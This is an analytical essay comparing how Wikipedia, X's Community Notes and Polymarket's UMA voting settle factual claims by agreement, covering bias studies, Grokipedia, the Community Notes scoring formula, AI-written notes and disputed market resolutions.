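Openness makes a verdict more trustworthy when a mistake would probably have come to light. Suppose one panel in five makes a serious mistake in combining its members' judgements, and outsiders who can see everything would find 60 per cent of these mistakes. If they look and find nothing, the chance that the panel made one falls from 20 to about 9 per cent. If the panel publishes everything and nobody reads it, the chance is still 20 per cent. Outsiders can't check an opaque panel's work, so its verdict can't become more trustworthy in this way, although it may be just as correct.

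Outsiders who inspect a process can also easily spot a chair who changed the rule after the vote, or a panel that ignored its dissenters, but they are much less likely to notice a mistake they make themselves. Eddy Palmer was open about which stain he used to look for bacteria in the stomach. Any reader with a microscope could have checked his result, but hardly anyone did for twenty-five years.

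## Public systems that settle factual claims by agreement

Wikipedia, X (formerly Twitter) and the betting site Polymarket all settle factual claims by agreement and are fairly open about it, but they differ in who has to agree and about what. On Wikipedia, tens of thousands of volunteers check and correct one another's work every month. X publishes the ratings and the code that decide which corrections appear under its posts. Polymarket sends disputed outcomes to a vote on a blockchain, a ledger that anyone can read.

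### What Wikipedia's editors agree about

Wikipedia's editors try to report what reliable published sources have established, and they may not add their own research. Under the site's verifiability policy, readers must be able to check that such a source supports a claim. Until 2012, the policy opened with the slogan "verifiability, not truth". When reliable sources conflict, an article should cover each view in proportion to its prominence in those sources.

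When Wikipedia editors disagree, they argue on a public page attached to the article. If that fails, they can invite comments from others, and an editor who took no part in the discussion then judges what the consensus is. Like the chair of an internet engineers' working group, this editor is supposed to weigh the arguments rather than count votes. For example, if ten fans want the article to say that critics loved a film, and one editor shows that the reviews were bad, the judgment should go to the one editor.

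Wikipedia requires published sources for its claims, so it is only as good as those sources. In 1980, an encyclopedia with this rule would have attributed ulcers to acid, and Robin Warren couldn't have added the bacteria he had seen in Perth because he hadn't published anything about them. The rule still seems worth having, since a site that let people add their own discoveries would attract far more cranks than people with real findings.

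Sources can also copy Wikipedia. In 2008 an American student edited the article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it is also called the "Brazilian aardvark", a name he had made up. Newspapers repeated the name, and Wikipedia's editors later cited one of them as the source. A reader who treated the newspapers as independent sources would have counted one student's claim several times.

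### Accuracy and bias

In 2005 the journal *Nature* asked experts to review entries on 42 science topics from Wikipedia and *Encyclopaedia Britannica* without telling them which was which. They found about four mistakes per entry in Wikipedia and three in *Britannica*. *Britannica* disputed the method. The study is old and covers only science, where good sources mostly agree.

Political topics are harder to settle by agreement. In 2018, Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu compared nearly 4,000 pairs of Wikipedia and *Britannica* articles on American politics, measuring slant by the use of phrases that Democrats or Republicans in Congress favour. Wikipedia leaned further towards the Democrats than *Britannica* did, but the gap was smaller for articles that editors had revised more often. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) notes that researchers often blame Wikipedia's bias on a lack of diversity among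 its editors. Feng Shi and colleagues reported in 2019 that politically mixed groups of editors tended to produce better articles than groups that leaned one way. They measured quality on Wikipedia's own scale, so they showed only that mixed groups do better by Wikipedia's standards.

The Croatian edition of Wikipedia shows what can happen without a mixture of views among editors. From about 2011 to 2020, a group of administrators controlled it, blocked people who disagreed, and slanted its history in favour of Croatia's fascist wartime government. Its edit histories were open, like those of every other edition, and outsiders complained for years. But the people with the power to judge consensus had driven out most of the dissenters, so few opposing arguments remained for them to consider.

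### Grokipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its AI model Grok, on 27 October 2025. Readers can suggest changes, which Grok accepts or rejects. According to *What did Elon change?* (2025), Grokipedia began with 885,279 articles. Those published under Wikipedia's licence were on average 90 per cent similar to the Wikipedia originals, and the rest were 77 per cent similar.

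The less similar group of Grokipedia articles was 3.2 times as likely as the matching Wikipedia articles to cite a source that Wikipedia's editors consider "generally unreliable", and 13 times as likely to cite one they have blacklisted. Wikipedia was bound to do well on this test, because its editors avoid the sources on their own lists. But Grokipedia's 42 citations of Stormfront, a neo-Nazi website, are a problem regardless of those lists.

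Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's biographies of 1,614 American politicians. Among the 1,022 with voting records in Congress, the more conservative the politician, the more conservative the biography's author seems, and this relationship is about twice as steep on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. Grokipedia's biographies of the most liberal politicians read as further left than Wikipedia's, and its biographies of the most conservative ones read as further right. Across the full sample, Grokipedia's version reads as if a more conservative author wrote it for nine in ten Republicans but only about half of Democrats, which on its own looks like a bias towards Republicans.

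One possible explanation is that Grok relies more on how politicians describe themselves. Either way, the comparison can't show which encyclopedia is closer to the truth, because it measures only how much they differ.

Errors are easier to judge. Bill Adair, the journalist who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, began checking Grokipedia with its articles about him. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) also credits the site with finding obscure facts that Wikipedia could use.

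Outsiders can also fail to notice when an AI-written encyclopedia stops working. Mike Masnick, who writes for the blog Techdirt, quotes an investigation by the publication Lawfare that found Grokipedia had stopped processing suggested edits in April 2026 without any announcement. Lawfare's writers suggested adding that Elon Musk's company SpaceX had gone public in June, but their suggestion stayed "in review", as did the same suggestion from other readers. Monakhova reports in *Grok has resumed checking articles in Elon Musk's AI encyclopedia* that Grok has since started reviewing articles again. If all of Wikipedia's editors stopped work, anyone looking at the public list of recent changes would notice within minutes.

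### How Community Notes chooses a note

Volunteers on X can propose a note, usually a short correction with a source, for any post they think is misleading. Other volunteers rate the note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The programme began in 2021 as Birdwatch and at first showed a note when at least 84 per cent of raters found it helpful. A large group of like-minded people could easily reach that figure without anyone else's agreement.

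Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the rule that replaced it. An algorithm predicts each rating as

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

Here μ is the overall average, and the rater's intercept, iᵤ, is how generous that rater usually is. The viewpoints of the rater and the note are fᵤ and fₙ, so their product is positive when the viewpoints match and negative when they clash. The note's intercept, iₙ, is the helpfulness left after accounting for the other terms. X shows a note only if iₙ reaches 0.40.

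The algorithm infers people's viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, without any direct information about their politics. Methods for weighting judges without an answer key infer competence in much the same way. X allows only one dimension of viewpoint, so a person who sides with the left on taxes and the right on immigration still gets a single number (*Two Fault Lines*, 2026).

Suppose that μ and iᵤ add up to 0.3 for every rater, and that each rater's viewpoint is either +1 or −1. A "helpful" rating is then 0.7 above what the rater's habits predict, and the note's two numbers, iₙ and fₙ, have to account for the difference. If raters from both camps find the note helpful, fₙ can't explain their ratings, because any value that raises the prediction for one camp lowers it for the other. The difference therefore has to come from iₙ.

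If all the raters come from the +1 camp, however, any pair of numbers with iₙ + fₙ = 0.7 fits perfectly. The algorithm chooses between them by charging a penalty for large numbers, and the penalty on intercepts is five times as heavy:

0.15 × iₙ² + 0.03 × fₙ².

The pair with the smallest penalty has fₙ equal to five times iₙ, so iₙ is 0.7/6, or about 0.12, and adding more supporters from that camp cannot raise iₙ further.

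The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that it has the same effect as starting every note with about nine imaginary ratings that pull its intercept towards zero. With that included, the example works out as follows:

| Ratings received | Note's intercept | Note's viewpoint | Reaches 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 helpful from each camp | 0.48 | 0.00 | Yes |
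| 15 helpful from one camp, 5 from the other | 0.44 | 0.12 | Yes |
| 5 helpful from each camp | 0.37 | 0.00 | Not yet |
| 10 helpful from one camp, 10 unhelpful from the other | 0.14 | 0.46 | No |
| 20 helpful from one camp | 0.11 | 0.54 | No |
| 1,000 helpful from one camp | 0.12 | 0.58 | No |

(The real algorithm estimates the raters' numbers at the same time and applies several further checks.)

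Laprevotte points out that under the rule, oddly, a "helpful" rating from somebody who likes nearly every note can lower a note's score, because it brings down the average. Such a rating is only weak evidence that the note is good, but it surely shouldn't count against the note.

Wojcik and colleagues tested the new rule by showing people misleading posts with and without notes. In one survey, notes selected under the old 84 per cent rule made people 22 per cent less likely to agree with the post, compared with 41 per cent for notes selected under the new rule. But the researchers had also used that survey to choose the new rule from several algorithms, which tends to make the chosen one look better than it is. In their next survey, the new rule's figure was 26 per cent.

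Outsiders can check the calculations by running the published code on the published ratings. *Request a Note* (2025) reports that doing so reproduced the official status of 99.7 per cent of notes.

### Accurate notes that few people see

In a 2024 study, medical experts examined notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged about 97 per cent of them entirely accurate. That is a high rate, but vaccines are a subject on which raters can find good sources. *Fact-check?* (2026) covers a wider range of subjects, using 19,042 posts that users had asked Grok to check. X showed a note on 7.0 per cent of the posts that Grok judged inaccurate and 1.6 per cent of those it judged accurate. Grok can be wrong, and in any case more than a third of the notes on posts it judged accurate didn't dispute the main claim, but dealt with things like missing context.

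If Grok was roughly right, Community Notes fails mainly by leaving inaccurate posts without a visible note, since 93 per cent of them had none. Laprevotte reports that X shows about 9 per cent of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that 30.2 per cent of the notes X had displayed by July 2024 later disappeared as more ratings came in.

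Delay makes notes less effective because posts spread fast. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which notes that appeared within 12 hours cut reposts by about half, compared with less than 10 per cent for notes that took around 48 hours.

Most hidden notes are still waiting for enough ratings, which may never come. Laprevotte studied older notes that had passed every check except the one for number of ratings. Of these, 44 per cent received no more ratings from qualified raters after their first day. He proposes publishing a note once its support is at least as strong, on every measure, as that of several notes X has already shown. On past data, this rule would have added 35,945 notes, which ordinary raters liked about as much as the notes that X's rule chose and his did not.

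Other notes get plenty of attention and still don't appear. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a rumour that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral election. It began with a screenshot of the Associated Press website, taken while the agency was updating the totals. The agency, the state's governor and law enforcement all disputed the rumour, and professional fact-checkers wrote about it. Volunteers and AI systems proposed notes, but none passed. Requiring approval from both camps gives each something close to a veto, so the system often gives no answer on the most partisan claims.

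### When the company writes the notes

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes, which people then rate in the usual way. In the first seven months, X showed 18.0 per cent of the AI notes and 8.9 per cent of the human ones, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*.

By June 2026 one AI system, the Community Writer, was producing 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those shown. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the engineers who run Community Notes built the system. They also report that AI writers have helped to raise the number of notes shown each day by 86 per cent. The Miller cited here is Brad Miller of X, not the philosopher Boaz Miller.

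DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, points out that X has regained much of the power that its notes programme was meant to give away. In September 2026, six AI accounts run by the company wrote 55 per cent of the notes that raters approved. Their notes were no more successful than those of other leading AI writers, with only about 9 per cent succeeding when deleted notes are counted. But X can afford to draft enormous numbers of notes, about 240,000 in June alone, whereas outsiders have to pay for access to the same data.

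Human raters still decide which notes appear, and Miller and colleagues stress that their system has to follow the same rules as any other AI writer. I think this protects readers from notes that people can see are bad, but not from a slanted choice of which posts to correct, because raters can only judge notes that have been proposed. On 42 per cent of the posts with an approved note, no human had proposed a note.

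X also trained one of the Community Writer's models on what raters had found helpful. A system trained this way learns to write notes that people approve of. Those notes will usually be accurate, but where raters share a mistaken belief, the system will learn to repeat it. The Community Writer's other checks, such as comparing a note with screenshots of its sources, may catch some of these errors.

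Raters are in short supply too. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that proposed notes rose by 59 per cent between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35 per cent, which implies that total ratings rose by only about 3 per cent. DiResta reports that 88 per cent of all notes remain without a verdict, a share that has hardly changed in three years.

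Meta, TikTok and YouTube have copied the idea. In 2025 Meta ended its professional fact-checking programme in the United States and introduced notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, based initially on X's published algorithm. Outsiders can't rerun Meta's version. Laprevotte writes that Meta shows 6 per cent of proposed notes, and that Meta has decided not to introduce the system in more countries because it is too slow and too easy to manipulate. After the American midterm elections in November 2026, Mantzarlis (2026) found in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* that Meta's volunteers behaved differently from professional fact-checkers.

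### Raters who learn to agree

In September 2022 the programme began to score raters by how often they matched the final verdict on a note. New members had to reach a minimum score before they could write notes. The scheme rewards people who judge well, but also people who guess what others will say.

Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings before and after the change. The share of raters in the smaller camp fell from 41.6 to 36.2 per cent, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people who were active in both periods, the correlation between how much raters agreed with a note's viewpoint and how they rated it fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Controversial topics also attracted relatively fewer notes. The researchers conclude that people in the minority were hiding what they thought.

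That may be right, but people's viewpoints would also predict their ratings less well if they began to rate notes on their merits instead of their politics. Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022, weeks after the change, so who took part and what they argued about were also changing for other reasons. Still, if even some of the shift came from guessing, the algorithm has a problem. Approval from the other camp is valuable because that camp would normally object, and it loses that value if raters approve only to protect their scores.

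### Paying people to vote with the majority

On Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Polymarket leaves it to UMA, a blockchain system with its own digital token that anyone can buy, to declare whether the event happened.

Most claims are settled without a vote. One person proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit, and the proposal stands if nobody objects within a set period of two hours to two days. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that people dispute only about 1.5 per cent of proposals. Disputed proposals go to UMA's token holders, who vote in proportion to the tokens they have committed. They vote in secret and then reveal their choices, so that nobody can copy another voter. The whole process takes two to four days, and voters on the losing side forfeit part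 of their tokens.

UMA calls the losing votes incorrect, but its only test of correctness is the vote itself. Suppose a voter has $100,000 in tokens and would lose 0.1 per cent of them, or $100, by voting with the minority. She is sure the answer is no but thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that most of the others will vote yes. Voting no would cost her $70 on average, and voting yes would cost her $30. Her own belief about the answer affects these expected losses only if it helps her predict how others will vote.

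The truth is usually a very good clue to how others will vote. If a football team won 3–0, every voter expects the others to know this and say so, which makes the truth the easiest answer to coordinate on. The system can fail when something else is easier to coordinate on, as when restaurant inspectors could earn more by judging from the name on the sign. Voters can also coordinate on the expected vote of someone known to hold many tokens. If a quarter of the votes are certain to be yes, a simple majority requires just over a third of the rest. A 65 per cent threshold requires a little over half of the rest, but the certain votes give the other voters a reason to vote yes too.

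UMA's main protection is meant to be that an attacker would have to buy so many tokens that the attack would cost more than it earned. But large holders already have their tokens, and an attacker who buys some keeps most of them afterwards, losing money mainly if their price falls. A voter who has bet on the outcome may also stand to win far more than the penalty for voting with the minority. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) and *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) both warn that a few large holders can influence results.

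### The minerals deal

Early in 2025 Polymarket let people bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. The two governments didn't sign a deal until 30 April, but in late March UMA's voters decided that the answer was yes. Trading on the question had reached about $7 million. Traders who studied the public records reported that one holder had used three accounts to cast around five million tokens, about a quarter of the votes.

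Many traders who lost money called this an attack. Others thought that the large holders had no bets in the market and had been careless, or had followed one another to avoid the penalty. There was also some case for a yes answer, since officials had agreed on terms in February before a public argument at the White House stopped the signing. But Polymarket had told traders that agreeing on terms didn't count. It admitted that the result went against its guidance, but refused refunds because the market had followed its rules.

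The system's public records helped people find the concentration of votes, but only after the vote, when they could do nothing about it. The records show accounts but not the people behind them or their motives, so people couldn't learn from them why the holder voted yes.

In August 2025 UMA's token holders voted to let only approved accounts, initially 37, propose outcomes for Polymarket's markets, though anyone can still object. Polymarket also began using an automatic data feed to settle some markets on digital currency prices, which is sensible because those questions never needed a vote. Neither change would have stopped the minerals decision. According to *Whether Is Not When* (2026), token holders still decide every disputed outcome that reaches UMA.

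In June 2026, Polymarket's $345 million market on peace with Iran went into dispute. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) reports that the governments had reached an interim agreement, but the contract required a "permanent" one. Everybody could read the agreement, so the dispute was about what "permanent" meant. Consensus can legitimately settle the meaning of a word, as it does for other conventions, but people had already bet on their own readings. The next month, a lawsuit alleged that Polymarket's way of deciding outcomes is open to manipulation, according to *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026).

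### What each kind of agreement is worth

Fairness aside, agreement between opposing camps can be powerful evidence because approval is more informative when it goes against the rater's own side. Suppose a note corrects a left-wing politician. Right-wing raters call such notes helpful 95 per cent of the time when they are accurate and 85 per cent when they aren't. Left-wing raters call them helpful 40 per cent of the time when they are accurate and 10 per cent when they aren't. Approval from a right-wing rater then multiplies the odds that the note is accurate by about 1.1, while approval from a left-wing rater multiplies them by 4. It takes about twelve right-wing approvals to match the evidence from one left-wing approval, even if all the raters judge independently.

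A missing note is much weaker evidence than a published one. If a claim matters a great deal to left-wing raters, they might approve only 5 per cent of accurate corrections to it and 1 per cent of inaccurate ones. A correction would then almost certainly fail whether or not it was accurate. So readers should take a note seriously, but shouldn't conclude anything from the lack of one.

Wikipedia's editors can publish a claim without both camps' approval. They could have reported what the election officials and the Associated Press had found about the Los Angeles rumour, and they would have been right. This works when the sources have checked the facts separately, but it works badly when the sources copy one another or when editors let their own politics decide which sources count as reliable. A camp that distrusts all the sources will also distrust the article, however accurate it is.

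A vote weighted by money always produces an answer, because Polymarket has to pay somebody. It resembles the binding arbitration that Nicholas Rescher's two firms accept, except that UMA's voters may have a stake in the outcome, which an arbitrator shouldn't have. The vote is good evidence when the facts are plain and all the voters know that the others can see them, but few people need a vote in those cases.

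In 1980, none of the three systems could have exposed the mistaken theory that stomach acid caused ulcers. Wikipedia would have cited the textbooks. Left-wing and right-wing raters had no reason to disagree about stomach acid, so a note defending the theory would have passed easily. Token holders would have expected one another to look up the accepted answer.

Wikipedia, X and Polymarket would have responded differently once the accepted answer changed. Wikipedia's editors could have rewritten the article as soon as good sources changed, and kept the old version available to readers. X locks the status of a note two weeks after it is written, which is sensible for posts that people have forgotten by then but would leave a wrong note in place. On Polymarket, people who bet correctly on the cause of ulcers would have lost their money, and wouldn't have got it back when the truth became known.
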